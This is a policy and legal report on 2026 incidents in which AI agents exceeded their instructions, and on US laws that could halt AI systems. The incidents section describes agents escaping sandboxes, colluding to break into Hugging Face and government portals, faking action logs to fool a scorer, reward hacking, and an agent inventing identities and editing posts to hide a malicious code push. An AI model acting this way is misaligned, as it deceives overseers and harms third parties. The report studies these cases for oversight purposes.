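In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal does not cover Lin's August judgment, which would need a separate appeal. If the Ninth Circuit upheld her findings on retaliation and the D.C. Circuit kept its ruling, the two appeals courts would have drawn opposite conclusions about the government's motive from largely the same events. The losing side in either case could then ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

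## Do these systems act outside their instructions? The incidents and tests

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of real organizations while trying to finish tasks that developers or testers had given them. No one at the suppliers intended these break-ins, which makes them different from the risk the Pentagon's lawyers raised in the Anthropic litigation, that a supplier might deliberately hide a harmful function in a model. Nearly all the documented cases come from testing or training, where people often switch off some of a model's safeguards, so they are better evidence of what such agents can do than of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

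### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began as a routine test in early July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to the internet. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report that it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

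Some agents found a flaw in an internal service that supplied software to all of them. The flaw let them reach the internet, and the service gave them a place to leave messages for one another. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands inside Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also stole working credentials for several of the company's other services.

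Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organization METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Each agent had been instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group.

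The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI says the agents wanted solutions from Hugging Face to copy, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the behavior is more worrying, because an agent that studies how people check its work could use what it learns on other tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. These fakes were small trials aimed at the scorer, not at human reviewers.

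OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, chose which data to hand over and could remove confidential material, though the investigators say they noted any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment. They had far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. That model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that it misled them.

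OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. On May 8, an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open the files it needed, so it tried to break through the same internal service. By May 26, other agents had reached the internet that way, and an internal team noticed some of this. A security tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found, and resumed cyber tests on July 7, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

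Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, after another alarm, and then told Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with American frontier models, but their guardrails hindered the work, so it used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

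### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine requested data from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance program. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got in anyway. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

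The harm was small. OpenAI says that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The agent also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor."

The disclosure was slow and poorly handled. According to emails released to the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12. The company told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach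 nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the intrusion.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The company has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about misbehaving agents, but that figure is hard to interpret without a breakdown because it may combine break-ins with much milder misconduct.

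Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests. This let it warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI was reporting break-ins much faster, but its agents were still carrying them out.

### Claude and the tests run by Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into three real organizations. All six used a test environment from Irregular, an outside firm that builds cybersecurity tests for AI companies. Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's network. Claude was told there was no internet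 access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It realized in all four runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped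 once it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic found the incidents on July 24, told the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Irregular reported a similar incident to OpenAI on July 29. During a test in Irregular's environment that was also supposed to be offline, an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

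Google may have had a similar case in May. One sentence in the Ukrainian news story *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life, 2026) says that Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The story calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April. The Gemini claim needs better evidence.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs and simulations

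The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. In late July it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These counts are not a reliable comparison of the two models, because most of the actions grew out of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

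In the most serious run, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour.

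AISI then ran a more controlled test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, before its release in September. The test was fully simulated and again ran without the cyber filters. The model completed a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others would install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope.

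GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment and sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had reasoned that no person had written the reply. A government agency would gain little from requiring AI agents to ask before acting if no person is there to answer.

AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. An agent may act more recklessly than it would on a live network because it thinks nothing is real, or more carefully because it suspects a test.

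More capable models would also do more damage if they acted outside their instructions. In results AISI published in December, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models were told to break in, so the test did not measure whether they stay within their instructions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that some standard protections were off.

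### Who noticed, and how fast

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the affected party was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 10 |
| Three organizations that Claude entered | From April | Anthropic, July 24 | July 27; one had not yet responded by July 30 |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face itself; OpenAI made the link on July 20 | July 20 |
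| Open-source project in AISI's test | July 25–28 | A maintainer of the project; AISI, July 28 | Before AISI published its account in early August |

Once people knew what was happening, they stopped the agents quickly. AISI took an hour, and OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs soon after it investigated the July 19 alarm, although it didn't halt all use of the research model that had driven the attack until July 25. The long delays came before anyone noticed, or between noticing and telling the victim.

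These cases give mixed support for a government power to halt AI systems. No developer learned of an attack in progress and refused to stop it, so an official's order would have added little at that point. But an official who had learned of OpenAI's June 27 alarm might have asked for a pause before the agents reached Hugging Face. A duty to report such alarms promptly would therefore have mattered more than the power to halt the systems.

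The incidents also only partly fit the usual meaning of loss of control, in which a system pursues aims that its developer and operator did not intend and they cannot promptly stop it. The Hugging Face agents pursued unintended aims for days, and OpenAI was slow to stop them because it did not understand what it was seeing. Cleaning up was harder than stopping the runs. On July 19, agents from a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the service OpenAI had already repaired.

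### Faulty tests or faulty conduct

Anthropic argues that its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models were told to attack a target and that they were offline, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Developers have an interest in this explanation, but it also has independent support. Models from two rival companies made much the same mistake in Irregular's environment, attacking a real site because its name matched a fictional one. That similarity would be harder to explain if the models alone were at fault.

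Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, described the July incident as AISI having "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. By this description, the people who set up the test carried out the attack. AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents how they could use the open internet, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules.

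But AISI also saw agents misbehave in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. At Hugging Face, the instructions specified the permitted method, and the agents recognized that they were breaking the rules. A configuration error can explain how Opus 4.7 reached a real company's systems, but not why it kept going after it had recognized that they were real.

The Medicare case is the hardest to blame on test design. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It had an ordinary research question and was meant to use the internet, but a website rejected its request. The agent with the spreadsheet in May behaved much the same way. Office tasks like these are closer than hacking exercises to the work most government employees would give an agent.

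OpenAI's own review suggests that training was one cause. In some cases, a model broke out of bounds during training, completed the task and received a reward, which made the behavior more likely. Probing of this kind increased during one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack. This is still the developer's mistake, but a better sandbox would not correct it, because a tendency trained into the weights is present in every copy of the model, including copies run outside the developer's sandbox.

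The tendency extends beyond one company. AISI reported in July that every model it had tested at least sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations. It defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most such cheating is far less serious than breaking into another company's systems.

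It is uncertain how much of this behavior would persist in ordinary use. OpenAI says that, in preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. Nobody outside the company has published a check of these figures. The results also depend on safeguards outside the model, so a government running its own copy would benefit only if it installed comparable safeguards and maintained them itself.

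About 95% of the agents in the attack at Hugging Face used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The other 5% or so used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a public product. Customers are therefore unlikely to encounter the worst model involved, but they might well be using GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody has shown that any of these agents pursued a goal beyond finishing or faking its task. Anthropic says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. One of the outside investigators still called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. That is a fair description even without hidden motives, since breaking into a hospital's network, for example, is a security breach even if the agent is only trying to complete a spreadsheet.

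On balance, the test conditions explain much of how the agents got out and some of why they tried. But the models themselves decided to continue, and training had encouraged at least some of those decisions. It would be more reasonable to blame the tests if agents with clear instructions and solvable tasks reliably stayed within bounds. AISI's simulation suggests that clear instructions help but are not enough.

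### Drone boats in Navy trials

Contractor-built vessels have failed in quite different ways. In August 2025 Reuters reported on two accidents in recent US Navy tests. In one, off California, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software another drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, made the two boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain survived and declined medical attention.

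Reuters' unnamed sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running software from the defense company Anduril had failed in another Navy exercise off California that May. Sailors warned afterward that such failures could cost lives. Anduril responded that failure is a normal part of testing. That is true, but failures are more worrying when people are working in small boats nearby.

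The boats malfunctioned, and nothing in these accounts suggests that any of them pursued a goal of its own or found a way around a restriction. A malfunction can hurt a sailor as badly as deliberate disobedience can, but the remedies differ. More testing at sea, better links between different companies' software and clearer procedures for crews should make malfunctions rarer, but they would do little about an agent that understands a rule and breaks it. The first accident also shows that switching off a machine is not always safe, since the boat that stopped became an obstacle for another that was still moving.

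### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model can also do exactly what someone asks and still be dangerous if its judgment is poor. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested this in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model could choose from moves ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

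At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it knew a deadline was approaching.

Twenty-one games are too few to rank the three models, all of which are older than those involved in the incidents of summer 2026. Nothing real was at stake in the games, and one researcher designed the available moves. A human player in a game with no real casualties might also use nuclear weapons sooner than a president would.

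The experiment also doesn't show disobedience, because the rules allowed the use of nuclear weapons. It is evidence about the risk of relying on a model's advice. If a commander asked such a model for options during a crisis, its tendency to rule out retreat could skew the list before anyone saw it.

### Whether it has happened in government work

The language model break-ins described here happened in developers' own tests and training, in Irregular's tests for those developers, and in a government institute's study of the models. None happened in work a company was doing for a government under contract. AISI's case is the closest to government use, because officials ran the agents on the government's own research systems. The drone boats, by contrast, failed in trials the Navy was paying for.

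There is no publicly documented case of an AI agent exceeding its limits on a Pentagon network. This offers limited reassurance, because incidents can go undetected or unreported. Anthropic cannot see the logs on a classified network, so it could not report an incident there. The Australian government did not detect an intruder on its own portal, and OpenAI failed to recognize what several alarms about its own agents meant.

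A classified network may be safer in some respects, because it has no connection to the public internet and an agency can limit which tools an agent gets. But the ExploitGym agents were also supposed to have no internet connection, and they got out through a shared service that OpenAI had provided for their convenience. Classified networks have shared services too, and an agent that exceeded its permissions there could reach secret files without using the internet.

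The Pentagon could answer much of this question by searching its own logs, as Anthropic searched its 141,006 runs. If a search of similar size found no violations, with some outside check on the method, that would be good evidence that agents behave better in government service than they did in the laboratories. The incidents so far show that current models sometimes break rules they understand, but not how often they do so when working for the government.

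## What federal agencies may lawfully seize, disable or destroy

No federal statute gives an agency a general power to shut down a private AI system. If an AI agent working for the government broke into a public network, officials would have to stop it with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Those laws give agencies narrower powers over contracts, exports, factories, communications, foreign property, criminal evidence and drones. Many of these powers would leave the company's own servers running, and several exist to keep factories producing. In an emergency, the most useful tool is probably an ordinary search warrant.

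### Ending the contract and recovering government property

The mildest step is to stop buying. Standard federal contracts let a contracting officer suspend work for up to 90 days. The officer can also end the contract, either because the contractor has defaulted or because the government no longer wants the work. If the contractor is not at fault, the government pays for the work done so far, usually with a reasonable profit, but not the profit the contractor expected on the rest. The government keeps title to equipment it lent the contractor. After a default, it can also demand unfinished work and materials that the contractor made or bought for that contract. Under an "other transaction" agreement, like the one Anthropic had with the Pentagon, the government has only the rights it negotiated.

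These rights cover the government's property and its copy of a model, but not the developer's original weights or commercial servers. An agent the developer hosts can therefore keep working for other customers after the contract ends. A supply chain designation does not extend to the developer's weights or servers either.

Under 44 U.S.C. 3553, the secretary of homeland security can also order civilian agencies to stop using a product, by issuing an emergency directive when a threat endangers an agency's information systems. In December 2020, after hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network management program, the department's cybersecurity agency told civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the program. A directive can cover a system that a contractor runs for an agency, but it goes to the head of the agency, who then has to make the contractor comply. Directives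 do not apply to Pentagon or intelligence systems.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 12

The only publicly known case in which the government forced a frontier model offline involved export controls. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

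Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main demand was that Anthropic, until further notice, get a license before sending Mythos or Fable to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

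Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that he had given no specifics. It said officials had described a jailbreak only orally, and that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier models.

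Spencer Fane's account of the jailbreak sounds more serious. According to that account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities and also to write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic's tests reportedly reproduced the results with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. If so, the order did little to stop a determined attacker, who could have switched to another product. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government does not appear to have published an assessment to compare with them.

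Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, was responsible for such assessments.

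Kessler also said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but Commerce can impose a new license requirement on a company by letter without their approval. That made the order fast, but it also meant no other department had to agree before the models went offline.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

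Lutnick relied on two provisions. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Just Security notes that Commerce has often sent such notices, which lawyers call "is informed" letters, to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

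The intelligence provision concerns specific countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the rule unprecedented. It accepts, however, that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

More fundamentally, most users of Fable 5 never received the model. They sent prompts to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, while the weights stayed on those servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein points out that the House would hardly have needed that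 bill if Commerce already had the power.

Export law treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in Chicago, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. But the rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt meets that test. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory can imitate a model by distillation, which requires only the model's answers. The essay offers object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a counterexample. Skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule on disclosures to foreign nationals expressly excludes object code.

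Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that might survive this objection. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a working attack program that Fable 5 wrote for a foreign user might qualify. The user would actually receive that program. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, and his letter did not identify any controlled item whose development or use required them. A license requirement for certain outputs would have been easier to defend and less disruptive, if Anthropic's filters could reliably block those outputs.

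The order therefore had its strongest legal basis against Anthropic's own foreign employees, since those who work directly with the weights do receive the technology, but applying it to them did the least good.

*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), an announcement from Sam Liccardo's office, said that two Democrats and two Republicans had asked Lutnick on June 18 for his legal authority and technical evidence. Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts export control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable.

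### How the order ended

On June 26, Lutnick eased the controls by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. The withdrawal probably left the court in the Legion case with little to decide, so it is still unsettled whether remote access counts as an export.

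In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the improved safeguards and reportedly agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." This does not settle the earlier dispute about how dangerous the flaw had been.

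Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." He set no criteria and promised no hearing. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI objected that this should not become the long-term default.

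President Trump's June 2 executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary process. That threat makes the process less voluntary than the order suggests.

The order had a serious gap as a way to stop a dangerous agent, because it did not prevent American staff from running Fable 5 on American servers. A company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving its American customers, and an agent with no foreign users could have kept working inside the United States.

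### Making a company supply its product

Officials may also want to keep a system available when its supplier wants to withdraw it. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, gives the president two ways to do this. Under 50 U.S.C. 4511, he can require a company to accept certain contracts and fill them before anyone else's. He can also allocate goods, services and the use of facilities on almost any terms he thinks national defense requires.

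Agencies routinely use the priority power under the Defense Production Act. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) counts about 300,000 uses a year by the Pentagon alone. Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, describes the Act's allocation wording as the sort of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching." Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define its limits. Baker also says the Act does not require companies to accept less than fair market value.

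On February 24, 2026, Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legality of doing so depended on what Hegseth wanted the company to do. If he wanted the same Claude without the two contractual limits, the government could say it was changing only the terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Commerce's regulations generally let companies refuse a priority order for something they do not supply, but they let Commerce override that exemption. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad allocation power slightly favors the government.

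An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result looks much more like a new product. In 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one federal magistrate judge refused, ruling that Congress had not given the courts that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act than it did then, because the Act expressly lets the president compel production. But Anthropic might argue that training choices are speech, a question the courts have not settled.

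Hegseth never carried out the threat to invoke the Act and chose the supply chain designation instead. The two were hard to reconcile, because invoking the Act would have required him to argue that Claude was necessary for national defense, while the designation required him to find that Claude endangered it. Such a threat can still work without a lawsuit, because refusing a valid order is a crime. A company that doubts an order's legality therefore has good reason to comply under protest and ask a court for emergency relief.

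The Defense Production Act is in force until December 11, 2026. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it in stages to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension (Congressional Record, 2026) is part of a temporary funding law that Trump signed in early September. A separate bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the Act for five years.

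Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that if the Act lapses again, agencies cannot award new contracts with priority ratings. They can arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already have a rating. The administration's most recent uses of the Act have been much milder than Hegseth's threat. In June it approved voluntary agreements among munitions makers, and on October 22 Trump made federal financing possible for oil projects.

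Title II of the 1950 Act authorized the president to requisition property needed for national defense, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Officials can still use the Act to force a supplier to sell its product, but not to confiscate the supplier's servers.

A lawyer might argue that the president could use the allocation power to shut down an AI agent indirectly. Allocating a data center's computing capacity to a government project would push the agent off the machines. No court has approved using this power, which is meant for distributing scarce resources, to shut something down.

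### Taking possession of a plant or a network

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is the most important precedent for any forced takeover. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Congress had passed two statutes that allowed a president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them.

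Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence is now the usual way to analyze such disputes. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Congress had considered and rejected a broad seizure power in 1947, which hurt Truman's case. A president who seized a data center without statutory authority would face a similar argument, because Congress deliberately let the requisition power lapse in 1953.

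That power came from one of the two statutes the Court discussed. The other is still in force as 50 U.S.C. 3816. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If a company refuses or fails to fill the order on time, the president can immediately take possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have a government agency operate it. No president appears to have seized a plant under this provision.

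A data center could well be an "other facility." Access to a language model is less clearly an article or material, and a general-purpose model is not exclusive to the armed forces. A special military version such as Claude Gov would fit better. The government would also have to place an order and wait for the company to miss the deadline before taking over the facility. It could operate the facility only to produce what the military needs, so a seizure meant purely to switch off an agent would be hard to justify under the statute.

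The industrial mobilization statute, 10 U.S.C. 4882 (numbered 2538 until 2022), applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. It lets the president, through the secretary of defense, seize a plant that could make weapons or other necessary military supplies if its owner refuses an order. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, so government lawyers could argue that this condition is met. A company would contest that argument, and courts have read "time of war" differently in different statutes.

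Section 706 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606, comes closest to letting the president shut down the internet. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the president can close radio stations, remove their equipment or put them under government control. The power over wire communication requires a war or threat of war. Congress added the wire provision in January 1942, soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

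The legal definition of wire communication includes the facilities and services needed to carry signals by cable. That would cover a data center's external fiber-optic lines, and cutting them might be enough to stop an attack. It is less certain that the definition covers the processors running a model, because they compute as well as transmit. No version of the statute would let a president close a wire facility in peacetime just because a commercial agent had malfunctioned.

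The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Courts have read "interest" broadly, and in 2002 a federal appeals court allowed the government to freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois because foreigners stood to benefit from them. The Act would still be hard to use against an American company that serves only American customers. It also excludes "informational materials," which the Harvard Law Review essay suggests might include a model's outputs.

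Blocking freezes property but does not transfer ownership. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack by foreigners, and only from a foreign person, organization or country that he finds took part. This power could apply to servers in Virginia owned by Iranian intelligence, but an American contractor's servers would not become Iranian property just because an Iranian hacker had taken control of the agent running on them.

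### Search warrants and forfeiture

Search warrants lack most of these limits. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge can authorize agents to seize evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. The owner need not be a suspect, and the government does not have to declare an emergency. A judge can approve an application by telephone.

Federal agents have used warrants to seize equipment in data centers. In June 2011, FBI agents looking for one customer's machines took several racks of servers from a facility in Virginia, and unrelated websites went offline. Warrants can also authorize remote operations, as in 2021, when a federal court in Texas let the FBI enter hundreds of privately owned email servers and delete access tools that hackers had installed, without first telling the owners. The FBI removed the hackers' code and left the owners' software alone,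 so the operation supports deleting a hijacker's program more clearly than deleting a company's model.

It is hard to identify a crime when an AI agent breaks into a network on its own. The main federal hacking statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, applies to people who knowingly or intentionally gain unauthorized access to computers or damage them. An agent is not a person, and its operator may not have intended the break-in. In Anthropic's three incidents, for example, the company had told its models that they were attacking a fictional target.

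Investigators need only probable cause, which is much less than proof. They could say that someone may have hijacked the agent or that an employee may have told it to attack. If the company kept the agent running after the FBI called, the case would be stronger because the company could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. A warrant would be hardest to justify if clearly nobody had intended the attack.

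Police can also enter without a warrant when waiting would put lives or serious property interests at risk. The Supreme Court has applied this exception to burning buildings and violent fights. It might well apply to an AI agent that was disabling a hospital's equipment, but probably not to one that was copying public records. The exception covers only what the emergency requires, so officers could probably disconnect a server but would then need to seek a warrant before examining its contents.

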